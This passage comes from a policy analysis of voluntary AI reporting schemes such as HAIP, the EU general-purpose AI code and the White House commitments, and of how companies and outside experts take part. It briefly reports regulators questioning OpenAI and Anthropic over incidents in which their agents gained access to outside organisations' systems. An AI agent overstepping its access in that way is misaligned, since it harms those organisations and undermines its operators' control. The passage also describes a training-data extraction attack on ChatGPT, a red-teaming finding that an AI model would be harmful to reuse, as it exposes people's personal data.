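The simplest reason that participants and researchers have suggested is public recognition. Ema and colleagues proposed letting participants use a HAIP logo under certain conditions, running an awareness campaign, and holding an annual summit in Hiroshima. The G7 had planned a brand before the first reports arrived, and the HAIP Brand now provides some of this recognition. The brand's effect is hard to separate from those of the new questionnaire and the French recruitment drive.

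One interviewee in Tokyo said that companies would have a strong reason to report if shareholders and institutional investors valued the framework. Ema and colleagues therefore suggested presenting it at investor events. They pointed out that investors' interest in environmental and social issues had already pushed companies to do more in those areas. Investors could be an effective audience because they can ask a company's board why it has not reported. So far, though, this is one person's expectation, and it doesn't show that investors use the reports.

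Procurement could offer a more direct reward. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments in the HAIP Friends Group, and large companies that deploy AI, consider counting meaningful HAIP reports in an organisation's favour when choosing suppliers, partners or projects to fund. They asked submitters how to strengthen incentives but did not say how many wanted this one. It would especially suit small firms, because a single public contract could easily justify the few hours that the new form takes.

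The word "meaningful" matters in that recommendation. Suppose a ministry scores bids out of 100 and gives five points to any bidder with a HAIP report. Every serious bidder would soon submit one, however thin, and the points would no longer distinguish between them. To avoid this, the ministry would have to read the answers that matter for the contract and ask for evidence. That takes skilled staff, but it would give companies a reason to write specific answers.

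Bogen and colleagues name no government that has adopted this approach. The OECD (2026) did not mention any procurement advantage when it launched version 2.0. The Friends Group adopted an action plan in March 2026, but CAIDP's short notice of it describes no incentives. A public buyer may already have an unannounced preference for companies that report, but that would not bring in new members, because companies can respond only to rewards they know about.

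Bogen and colleagues also suggest that civil society groups could recognise companies that both report adequately and govern AI well. They say developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers use the reports. Providing this information would take governments very little effort. A ministry could name the answers it relied on when drafting a rule, and companies that report in order to influence policy would then know whether anyone in government had read their reports.

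## Companies that declined or joined in part, and the effect of law

Organisations that stay out of a voluntary scheme rarely explain why, and the researchers who studied HAIP heard little from them. More is known about companies' decisions on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, just before the underlying legal duties took effect. Several large developers announced their decisions in those three weeks. Meta refused, xAI signed one of the three chapters, and Google signed but criticised the code's contents.

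### Meta's refusal

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter gives providers a form for documenting their models, and the copyright chapter helps them write a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, meaning a potential for large-scale harm.

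Meta declined all three. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that on 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Kaplan also shared other businesses' concerns about over-reach, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

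Copyright may have been a more specific motive for Meta's refusal. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, judged the transparency and safety parts of the code easy to comply with, which suggests that copyright was the hard part. Authors were suing Meta in the United States over books it had used for training, so a new promise about copyright could have been awkward. But Meta could have signed only the other chapters, so its refusal of the whole code suggests a wider objection or a wish to make a political point.

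Meta also released its main models as open weights at the time. A developer can't easily watch how people use a model once they download it, yet the safety chapter calls for signatories to keep assessing risks after release. Refusing the code did not remove this difficulty. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

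Google signed after raising similar objections. It warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, according to Agence Europe. Google sells cloud services to European businesses, which may prefer a supplier on good terms with the regulator, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. This fits the prediction that companies selling to other businesses have more reason to take part, although two companies are too few to test it.

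Meta was still not on the Commission's list on 9 September 2026, but by then it had agreed to a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Writing on the company's behalf in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) said that people need help identifying realistic AI-generated media. He also warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

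Meta may have signed the European code on content transparency because it had little reason to refuse. Reinisch says that Meta had been working on content labels since February 2024, so the code matched something it already did. The legal duty to label content was also about to take effect, and more than 180 organisations signed, so refusing would have brought Meta little benefit and some unwelcome attention. This narrower explanation seems more likely than De Biase's (2026) conclusion, in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, that Meta had evidently come to see the European scheme as intelligent.

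### xAI's signature on one chapter

xAI received the same invitation and signed only the safety and security chapter. It said on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

xAI chose the safety chapter, which involves the most work, including risk assessments, security measures and outside evaluations. The transparency chapter mostly involves filling in a form, so saving work doesn't explain the choice well. xAI may have chosen the chapter that would bring it the most credit, and it may have wanted to avoid detailed commitments about training data, which come up in both chapters it left out. Opting out gave it only limited relief, because the Act itself requires documentation,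 a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

xAI's position on the list had not changed by September 2026. The Commission notes there that the company must show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company loses the easier route to proving compliance for any chapter it leaves out.

Signing the safety chapter didn't exempt xAI from other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, xAI's social network, over its Grok tool. Manipulated sexually explicit images had appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms regardless of which AI codes their owners have signed.

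### How well the objections hold up

The usual reply to the complaint about legal uncertainty is that the law itself causes it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how, and that the EU published the code to address this ambiguity. A company that refuses the code still has the same duty, and must guess what the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will accept.

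The complaint is stronger if it concerns the code's own wording, because the AI Office is still deciding what some commitments mean. It discusses them with signatories in a taskforce. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 at which the office explained that monitoring after release can include analysing how people use a model. A company that signed in 2025 may not have expected this. But signatories heard the interpretation directly and could discuss it, while other companies had to wait for the office's report on 3 August.

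Kaplan's other complaint, that the code exceeds the law, has some basis. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the code adds that signatories should use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Defenders reply that companies don't have to sign and can withdraw at any time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that AI stakeholders had helped design the code and that it suited their needs, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

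The code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. In its FAQ, the Commission tells them to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused, but a company that must compare its measures with a code it rejected has reason to doubt that the code is entirely voluntary.

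The Commission says that signing involves less paperwork than proving compliance another way. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put every measure in place. The Commission wanted companies to sign, so a company might reasonably discount these assurances. xAI may be in the best position to compare the two approaches, because it relies on the code for safety and on its own methods for everything else.

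Some critics say the arrangement is too lenient. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If they are right, the code shares HAIP's main weakness, although the AI Office has investigative powers that the OECD lacks.

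### Meta and Mistral AI under HAIP

Meta's objections to the EU code don't explain its absence from HAIP. A HAIP report creates no new legal duty, and the OECD states that taking part doesn't count as compliance with any other framework. Meta helped design the HAIP questionnaire but has given no known public explanation for not answering it.

Meta may have joined the task force to influence the questions its competitors would have to answer, which it could do without disclosing anything itself. It may have avoided reporting because the questionnaire also covers data quality and intellectual property, and it was defending itself in court over copyright. Or it may have thought its own publications were sufficient. Google and OpenAI had also advised the OECD, faced copyright lawsuits and published their own safety documents, yet both reported twice.

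Mistral AI also advised on version 1 and, unlike Meta, joined the OECD's list of pledgers in May 2026. It had not reported by 30 November and has given no known reason for the delay.

Mistral AI may have delayed its report because waiting has few consequences, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. The work involved is an unlikely reason, because Mistral AI has signed all three chapters of the EU code and should already have much of the information that HAIP asks for. Cohere, which had also signed the EU code, pledged on the same day as Mistral AI and filed its report in the third quarter. Mistral AI may also have pledged partly because its own government was recruiting participants. If it reports early in 2027, the delay will matter little.

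### Chinese developers

Chinese developers can't currently join HAIP because China meets none of the eligibility conditions. In 2019 China endorsed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's, but that doesn't make its developers eligible.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, instead signed safety commitments organised by a domestic body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). They include testing models adversarially, protecting data and being more open about safety practices. They resemble the commitments Western developers made in Seoul, but they are pledges rather than answers to the HAIP questions, so readers can't compare the two groups'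 practices point by point.

Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the EU code, but none of the best-known Chinese developers was on its list of signatories in September 2026. Some may see little benefit in signing because they do limited business in Europe, or because Chinese rules already require them to file information about their generative AI services with the government. Others may be wary of giving a foreign regulator a detailed account of their models. Chinese developers don't all avoid international schemes, since Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

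EU law applies to these companies even if they sign nothing. Arab48 reports that the Commission sent requests for information to Chinese companies, among others, in August 2026. If China became eligible for HAIP, the number of Chinese companies that reported would be the first real evidence of how willing they are to report.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic takes part in every scheme covered in this section that is open to it, but in February 2026 it weakened one of its best-known promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage severe risks as its models become more capable. The policy is voluntary, although it also serves as the safety framework Anthropic agreed to publish under the Seoul commitments.

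Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace.

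Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since a pause could be very expensive for a company with fast-growing revenue. The two explanations are hard to separate because under both, Anthropic would not pause while its competitors continued. A sympathetic reader might add that a company is more honest if it withdraws a promise it no longer expects to keep. A critic would answer that the promise mattered because it applied when pausing was costly.

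The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic has since released a long risk report and a second HAIP report. The company now discloses more, but someone who counted only published reports would see steady or improving participation and miss that it also promises less.

HAIP's rules do little to reveal such a change. Anthropic's 2025 report consists mostly of links, so the company can change a policy, update the linked page and still act consistently with its report. A reporting scheme could address this by asking each organisation to list the commitments it has dropped or weakened since its last report. The list would probably take only a few sentences, and readers could then see whether a company had reduced its obligations while disclosing more.

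### How EU law changes the choice

Reporting under HAIP is voluntary, whereas providers of general-purpose models must comply with the AI Act and can choose only between two ways of proving that they do. Their duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is normally 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which for OpenAI would have been slightly less than €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

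The Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. These benefits matter more to a company the more it fears enforcement, so the law gives companies a reason to sign the code that the HAIP logo can't. The Commission said in 2026 that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed and were implementing the code.

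The number of signatories has nevertheless fallen. The European Commission announced 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission listed 28, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. By 9 September there were 21, plus xAI. AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight little-known organisations had gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing.

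It is unclear why the eight companies left, but they did so around the time enforcement began. The Commission lets companies sign if they might provide a general-purpose model in future, so some of the eight may never have had one. Such a company could gain publicity by signing in 2025 with little burden, and might reconsider once a regulator could ask whether it was keeping its commitments. The large developers all stayed, so the shorter list may be a more accurate picture of the providers that matter.

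The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. More than 30 other companies had to explain their copyright compliance and supply summaries of their training data. Those companies had not published such summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office, so their silence had attracted the regulator's attention, much as the theory of disclosure would lead one to expect.

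Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers either to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he has seen the office's approach at first hand, but he also has an interest in persuading companies to prepare.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but the AI Office still questioned them about incidents in which their agents had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how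 the companies had since changed their practices.

This is some of the clearest evidence on how useful voluntary disclosure is to a regulator. Both companies publish a great deal, but the office still needed to use its legal powers. The documents in question were not necessarily HAIP reports, but HAIP reports contain even less about particular incidents. Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, the office may have to depend on voluntary disclosure.

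The advantage of signing could also shrink if enforcement is weak. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement, according to ZDFheute. A company that expects few inspections and no fines has less reason to sign, or to follow the code carefully after signing.

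### American states, Japan and the White House

American state laws have turned some voluntary practices into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also publicly justify any material change to the framework, but they remain free to make changes like Anthropic's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers, and Illinois' SB 315 requires audits.

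SB 53 may also make voluntary reports more credible, because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban appears to cover HAIP reports, since it is not limited to documents that the law requires. A Californian developer that invented a testing programme in its report could lose its OECD listing and also face a fine in California. The risk of a fine might also lead lawyers to cut specific claims, which would make the reports vaguer. The law does not affect most HAIP participants, because they are too small, too far away or in a different business.

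Under Japan's 2025 AI law, businesses are expected to cooperate with the government, and officials can investigate problems and give guidance, but companies that don't comply face no fines. HAIP suits this system because a report lets a company show that it is cooperating. If participation in Japan stays high without penalties, that would suggest that good relations with a ministry can be reason enough to report.

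The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no federal enforcement mechanism, according to Mills's *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (2026). Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) also presents it as a promise to self-police.

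| Company | EU code, September 2026 | HAIP, to 30 November 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Reported in both rounds | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Advised on version 1; no pledge or report | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | No pledge or report | Signed |
| Mistral AI | All three chapters | Pledged; no report | Not a signatory |
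| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signed | Not eligible | Not a signatory |

Meta's signature on the accord is informative because, on paper, the accord isn't obviously less demanding than HAIP reporting. An outside auditor could learn more about a company than readers can learn from a HAIP report. However, the accord came from Meta's own government, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Meta's choices therefore fit equally well with its stated dislike of legal uncertainty and with a preference for promises that nobody can enforce. How Meta behaves when the auditors arrive should help show which explanation is right.

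### What a voluntary report adds where a law applies

A company that complies with the AI Act has done part of the work for a HAIP report. The French non-profit CeSIA compared the two in June 2026 and found that 80% of the questions in HAIP version 2.0 concern matters that the EU rules also cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with EU requirements, which is about 46% of all HAIP questions. A signatory can reuse much of its evidence but still needs new material for the rest.

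EU compliance saves companies little work on the HAIP form because the form is already short. It probably helps more with the internal coordination that HAIP participants had found difficult. But 15 of the 21 companies that have signed the whole EU code have never reported under HAIP, including IBM, ServiceNow and Aleph Alpha. Having the evidence ready evidently isn't enough to make a company publish it in another format.

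A HAIP report from a frontier developer adds little for the AI Office, which can demand more detailed information and fine a company that misleads it. But the Act requires providers to give most of their technical documentation to authorities and to companies that build on their models, rather than to the public, and the code asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this helps to manage systemic risk. So a researcher or small customer may learn things from a HAIP report that the regulator already knows but can't pass on.

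State laws narrow that gap for the largest developers, whose frameworks anyone can now read. Before SB 53, a reader who wanted to know how Meta managed severe risks depended on what it chose to publish. Now a developer covered by the law must publish a framework whether or not it reports to the OECD, so its absence from HAIP is weaker evidence that it is hiding something. A HAIP report can still add information on topics that these laws mostly leave out, such as data quality and labelling of AI content.

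The report adds most for organisations that the laws on advanced models don't cover. A French transport operator or a Canadian health company that uses another firm's model has no duty under SB 53 to publish a safety framework, and the AI Act's duties for model providers generally fall on its supplier. The report may be the only public account of how such an organisation handles AI risks that its customers can read. But these organisations have less to fear from the regulators that supervise frontier developers, so they need another reason to report.

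Frontier developers have kept reporting even though much of what they disclose overlaps with their legal duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all filed second HAIP reports in 2026, after the EU duties and SB 53 had taken effect. If they had joined only to prevent regulation, they would have had less reason to return. They may have returned to influence the next rules, or because linking to existing documents made reporting easy.

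## What academics and independent experts contribute

When the OECD published the first 19 HAIP reports, it counted "independent experts and academic institutions" among the participants. In a later analysis, it mentioned "smaller advisory or research institutions". Three submitters fit these descriptions: Fayston Preparatory School, the consultancy Data Privacy and AI, and West Lake, which offers research and education services.

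As Bogen and colleagues point out, the G7's documents open the scheme to academia and civil society as well as to companies. The three academic and independent participants all reported on themselves rather than checking AI developers' claims, and none gave a test result for any AI model.

### A school, a consultancy and a research firm

Fayston is a South Korean school with between 50 and 249 employees. Timothy Kang wrote its 2025 report alone, and it describes a framework he designed for governing AI in schools. The framework includes logs of possible misuse, red-teaming of educational software, quarterly reviews and a yearly outside audit. Kang acknowledged repeatedly that none of this was in use, and he invited the OECD and G7 to help him pilot the framework.

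Kang's openness makes the report easy to interpret when read in full, but single answers are more misleading on their own. Asked whether the organisation documents how it deals with reported incidents, he answered "Yes" and described a procedure that nobody had yet followed. He also named no AI tool that Fayston's teachers or pupils use. A parent would therefore learn little about AI at the school, although another school could borrow some of his ideas for its own policy.

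Data Privacy and AI, a German firm with fewer than ten employees, helps clients comply with the EU's AI Act and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Eight of the 39 answers in its 2025 report describe what the firm's consultant recommends to clients. The consultant answered "not applicable" to the question about testing in secure environments because they don't develop AI.

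Some of the consultant's answers are unusually frank. Asked about labelling AI-generated content, the consultant wrote, "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?" The firm also didn't share information about AI incidents publicly, because the consultant knew of no infrastructure for doing so in Germany. These answers could show the OECD what small firms lack, which a more polished report probably wouldn't.

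A prospective client could also use the report to judge the consultant's work before paying for advice. The consultant cites Article 50 of the AI Act for systemic risk, but that article is about transparency, and the rules on systemic risk begin at Article 51. The consultant also refers to a testing tool from AI & Partners, and says elsewhere in the report that they are a contributor to that company.

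West Lake is a division of an American organisation called Palo Alto Research. Bogen and colleagues list it as a micro enterprise, though it claims in its 2025 report to use "thousands of experts" to review proposals. Nineteen of its 39 answers contain one of two stock paragraphs about its partners and its spending on research, and 12 of those contain nothing else. One of the 12 is its reply to a five-part question on cybersecurity, which covered how often it reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

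West Lake's other answers are hard to check. It wrote that it tests models on its own and clients' equipment, but didn't name a model. It also credited "Mobile DNA technology" with protecting privacy and intellectual property, without explaining what the technology is. The report gives too little detail to judge whether West Lake handles AI well or badly. West Lake still appears on the OECD's list because the secretariat doesn't assess the substance of what organisations write.

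### What a report from a non-developer can tell a reader

Organisations that don't train models can still have something useful to report. A transport operator that uses AI to plan maintenance can explain which decisions it leaves to the software and who can overrule the software. A school can list the AI tools its pupils use. An adviser that neither builds nor runs an AI system has no AI risks of its own to describe, so its report is mostly about what it would like others to do.

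An adviser fits none of the three roles in version 2.0 of the framework. Bogen and colleagues had recommended separate guidance for advisory and research organisations. Without such guidance, a consultancy could still report as a deployer if it uses AI in its own work, such as drafting documents for clients. Clients would probably learn more from such a report than from a list of standards the consultancy recommends.

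Advisers' reports can also distort the OECD's findings about the whole group. In its analysis of the first 19 reports, the OECD wrote that "All participants reported using multi-layered strategies to manage AI risks". Fayston had not, because its framework was not in use, and Data Privacy and AI had mainly described its advice to others. These two organisations and West Lake account for 15% of the 20 reports in the OECD's fuller study of September 2025. In the OECD's 2026 analysis of 31 reports, each report can change a percentage by about three points. The OECD could avoid this problem by leaving plans and advice out of its counts of practices.

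The French research body CEA comes closer to what most people would call an academic institution. It is a large public organisation that develops AI as part of its research. The OECD named it as a pledger in May 2026, but it had not reported by the end of November. A report from CEA could explain how a laboratory with no product to sell decides whether a model is safe to release, which no submitter has been well placed to do.

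### Designing the questions and analysing the answers

Outside experts have contributed more to HAIP by working on the scheme than by reporting under it. The OECD's task force on version 1 included the German AI research centre DFKI, the French testing laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI. They brought experience that most of the companies on the task force lacked, since LNE tests other organisations' products and SaferAI assesses how AI companies manage risk. Their influence is hard to trace because the OECD's list doesn't show who proposed which question. For version 2.0 the OECD also took advice from "individual experts", whom it did not name at the launch.

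Version 1 included questions about whether an organisation draws on independent expertise, whether third parties can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who disclose them responsibly. It had no question about whether the organisation promises not to retaliate against those people.

Academics and think tanks did much of the analysis of companies' reports. Most of what is known about why companies take part and where their answers fall short comes from interviews by Ema and colleagues and a study by Bogen and colleagues. Bogen and colleagues also proposed more pointed questions about whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, and what the board oversees. They also suggested that companies update their reports after a major incident or a large jump in capability, instead of on a fixed schedule.

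Version 2.0 adopted some changes that the study recommended, including separate roles and a mix of closed and open questions. The study appeared in January 2026 and a pilot of the new version was open by March, so the OECD had probably settled much of the design before the study came out. Companies had also asked for these changes, so the researchers may have strengthened the case for them but were not solely responsible.

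Academics have also tried to help organisations write better reports. In January 2026, researchers published the University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)*, which is based on HAIP. They write that AI governance "is not something one person can do alone", and that it needs managers, engineers, lawyers, communications and personnel staff, and frontline workers. Kang's framework had one author and no users, so by this standard it was a governance proposal that his school had yet to put into practice.

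Some experts work with the scheme while arguing that it is not enough. CAIDP belongs to HAIP's Partners' Community, as do SaferAI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. It asked for enforceable rules, including a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control. Companies that cite civil society's support for HAIP should therefore be careful about which groups they name.

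### How outsiders report incidents and flaws

Analysts of HAIP reports can use only what organisations chose to disclose, but other outsiders collect their own evidence. Some record incidents, in which an AI system has already caused harm. Others look for flaws, which are weaknesses that could cause harm if someone exploits them or certain conditions trigger them.

The best-known collection of incidents is the AI Incident Database, established by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of a harm, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at more than 2,000 reports. The number of incidents is smaller, because several news stories may cover the same one. The total also doesn't show who submits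 reports. Even a breakdown by submitter often wouldn't show who uncovered the harm, because many submitters have only read about what a journalist or victim found.

The database can reveal harms that a developer left out of its own report, but only after someone makes them public. Kolt and colleagues note that it covers tangible harms from deployed systems and doesn't track vulnerabilities, near misses or anticipated risks. If a company stops a dangerous model just before release, the database will have no entry. Aviation collects near misses through confidential reports, but AI has no equally established system.

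Flaw reporting comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a weakness usually tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed this practice in 2023 with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually stopped repeating it and printed passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They reported the flaw to OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, so it had institutional support and knew how to approach a developer, while a student working alone might have had neither advantage.

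*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes ways to open this route to more people. Researchers would follow rules of conduct while testing and report flaws on a standard form, so that a developer can reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who act in good faith. Because the same trick often works on models from several companies, the paper also calls for shared infrastructure to pass a report on to everyone it affects. At present, a person who finds such a trick may have to contact each company separately, and some of those companies may have no suitable address for reports.

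Kolt and colleagues propose a different role, in which experts receive information instead of discovering it. Developers would tell governments, each other and selected experts in academia and civil society about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Only governments would see details of how developers build and train their models. The experts would advise governments on what to ask for. A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own, which would discourage free riding.

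The experts would need strong information security and would presumably have to keep much of what they learned secret. They could help a regulator understand a risk but couldn't warn the public about it. An outsider who finds a flaw independently knows less about the system but is freer to talk. Both roles are useful, but an expert who accepted confidential information might have less freedom to speak publicly about flaws they found independently.

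### Why outsiders take part, and what stops them

Among the three self-reporting organisations, Kang wanted partners for his framework, Data Privacy and AI had clients to attract, and West Lake mentioned its partners, clients and sponsors throughout its report. CAIDP wants to influence law. Academic researchers gain publications from analysing reports or finding flaws, and many also think the public should know about the risks. One person can have several of these motives, so they are a poor guide to whose work to trust, and a researcher who wants a publication may be more careful than a campaigner who seeks no personal benefit.

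However, research credit can draw attention to the wrong flaws. A surprising trick that works on a famous model makes a better paper than a tenth example of a customer-service system giving bad advice. Developers and the public might benefit more from the tenth example, because it shows that a problem keeps happening. A standard form would help by making routine reports quick enough to be worth filing even when they won't lead to a paper.

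Legal risk is a serious deterrent. To test a model for dangerous behaviour, a researcher may have to ask it for things that the company's terms of service forbid. The company could then suspend the researcher's account or, in the worst case, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared such reprisals. The paper asked developers for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend accounts for it. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted a different kind of safe harbour, for companies that disclose their own risks.

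When that paper appeared, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had programmes for people who find security problems, some with legal assurances. Most of the assurances covered ordinary computer security, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and protected research on harmful model behaviour less clearly. OpenAI, however, had extended its protection to academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. Companies can change these policies at any time, so researchers have to check the current terms before they start.

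Poor access also limits outsiders. Someone with an ordinary account can test a model only after its release, and can't see its training data or how the company monitors its use. Some testers get earlier access, as METR and Apollo did from OpenAI, but the developer chooses them. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next project has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does so.

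Finally, a company may ignore an outsider who finds a flaw, because HAIP doesn't oblige participants to reply. The OECD can delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, so outside evidence could have some effect, but the OECD's published rules describe no procedure for submitting it. A researcher who found that a company had stopped a testing programme it still claimed to run would have to write to the secretariat without knowing whether it would act.

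### Do outside contributors make reports more credible?

Independent scrutiny makes reports more credible mainly by making lies riskier. Suppose a company would gain 20 points from a false claim about safety testing and lose 100 if the claim were exposed. If it expects a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5 points, so it benefits from lying. If outside researchers raise the chance to 25%, the expected loss is 25 points and honesty becomes the better choice. Readers can then trust every company's report somewhat more, including those that no researcher has examined.

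Outside scrutiny supports some parts of a HAIP report much more than others, because outsiders can test only some of the claims. A researcher can check whether a public model gives instructions for making a weapon, but not whether the company's board discussed the risk. Scrutiny also does little for companies whose products attract no researchers. Most people who look for flaws choose well-known models, so a customer of a small healthcare supplier can't assume that anyone has tested its product.

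Funding and career ties like those Brookings disclosed can weaken the benefit too. Readers can allow for ties they know about, but if they later discovered undisclosed ones, they might distrust even the sound parts of the work.

Advisers that join for publicity have the opposite effect. A client who finds a consultancy on the OECD's list may not realise that a listing is not an endorsement. The harm is probably modest so far, because only three of the 25 first-round submitters were organisations of the kind described here, and anyone who opens West Lake's report will notice the repetition within a few minutes. The risk would grow if consultancies kept joining while large developers stayed away, because readers would then learn less from the label about the companies whose systems could do the most damage.

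Some advisers also use AI and have practices worth reporting, so excluding all advisers would be crude. The OECD could instead show each organisation's role beside its name, so that readers don't mistake a consultancy for a developer. It could also send back reports that use the same paragraph to answer a dozen questions. It could do this without judging whether an organisation's safety practices are good, and the secretariat already checks that every question has an answer.

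## Whether companies that join do what they promise

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence of each promise made by the 16 companies that had signed the American commitments first announced in July 2023. On average, they found evidence for just over half of what a company had promised.

### Scoring the White House commitments

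Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

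Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

The commitment on reporting weaknesses shows how the scoring worked. Companies promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A company earned the point for the second option only if it had extended an existing programme to cover AI. Adobe got the point because it had opened its programme to reports about Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as evidence of keeping the commitment, but did not get the point because it did not specify that the programme covered its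 AI systems.

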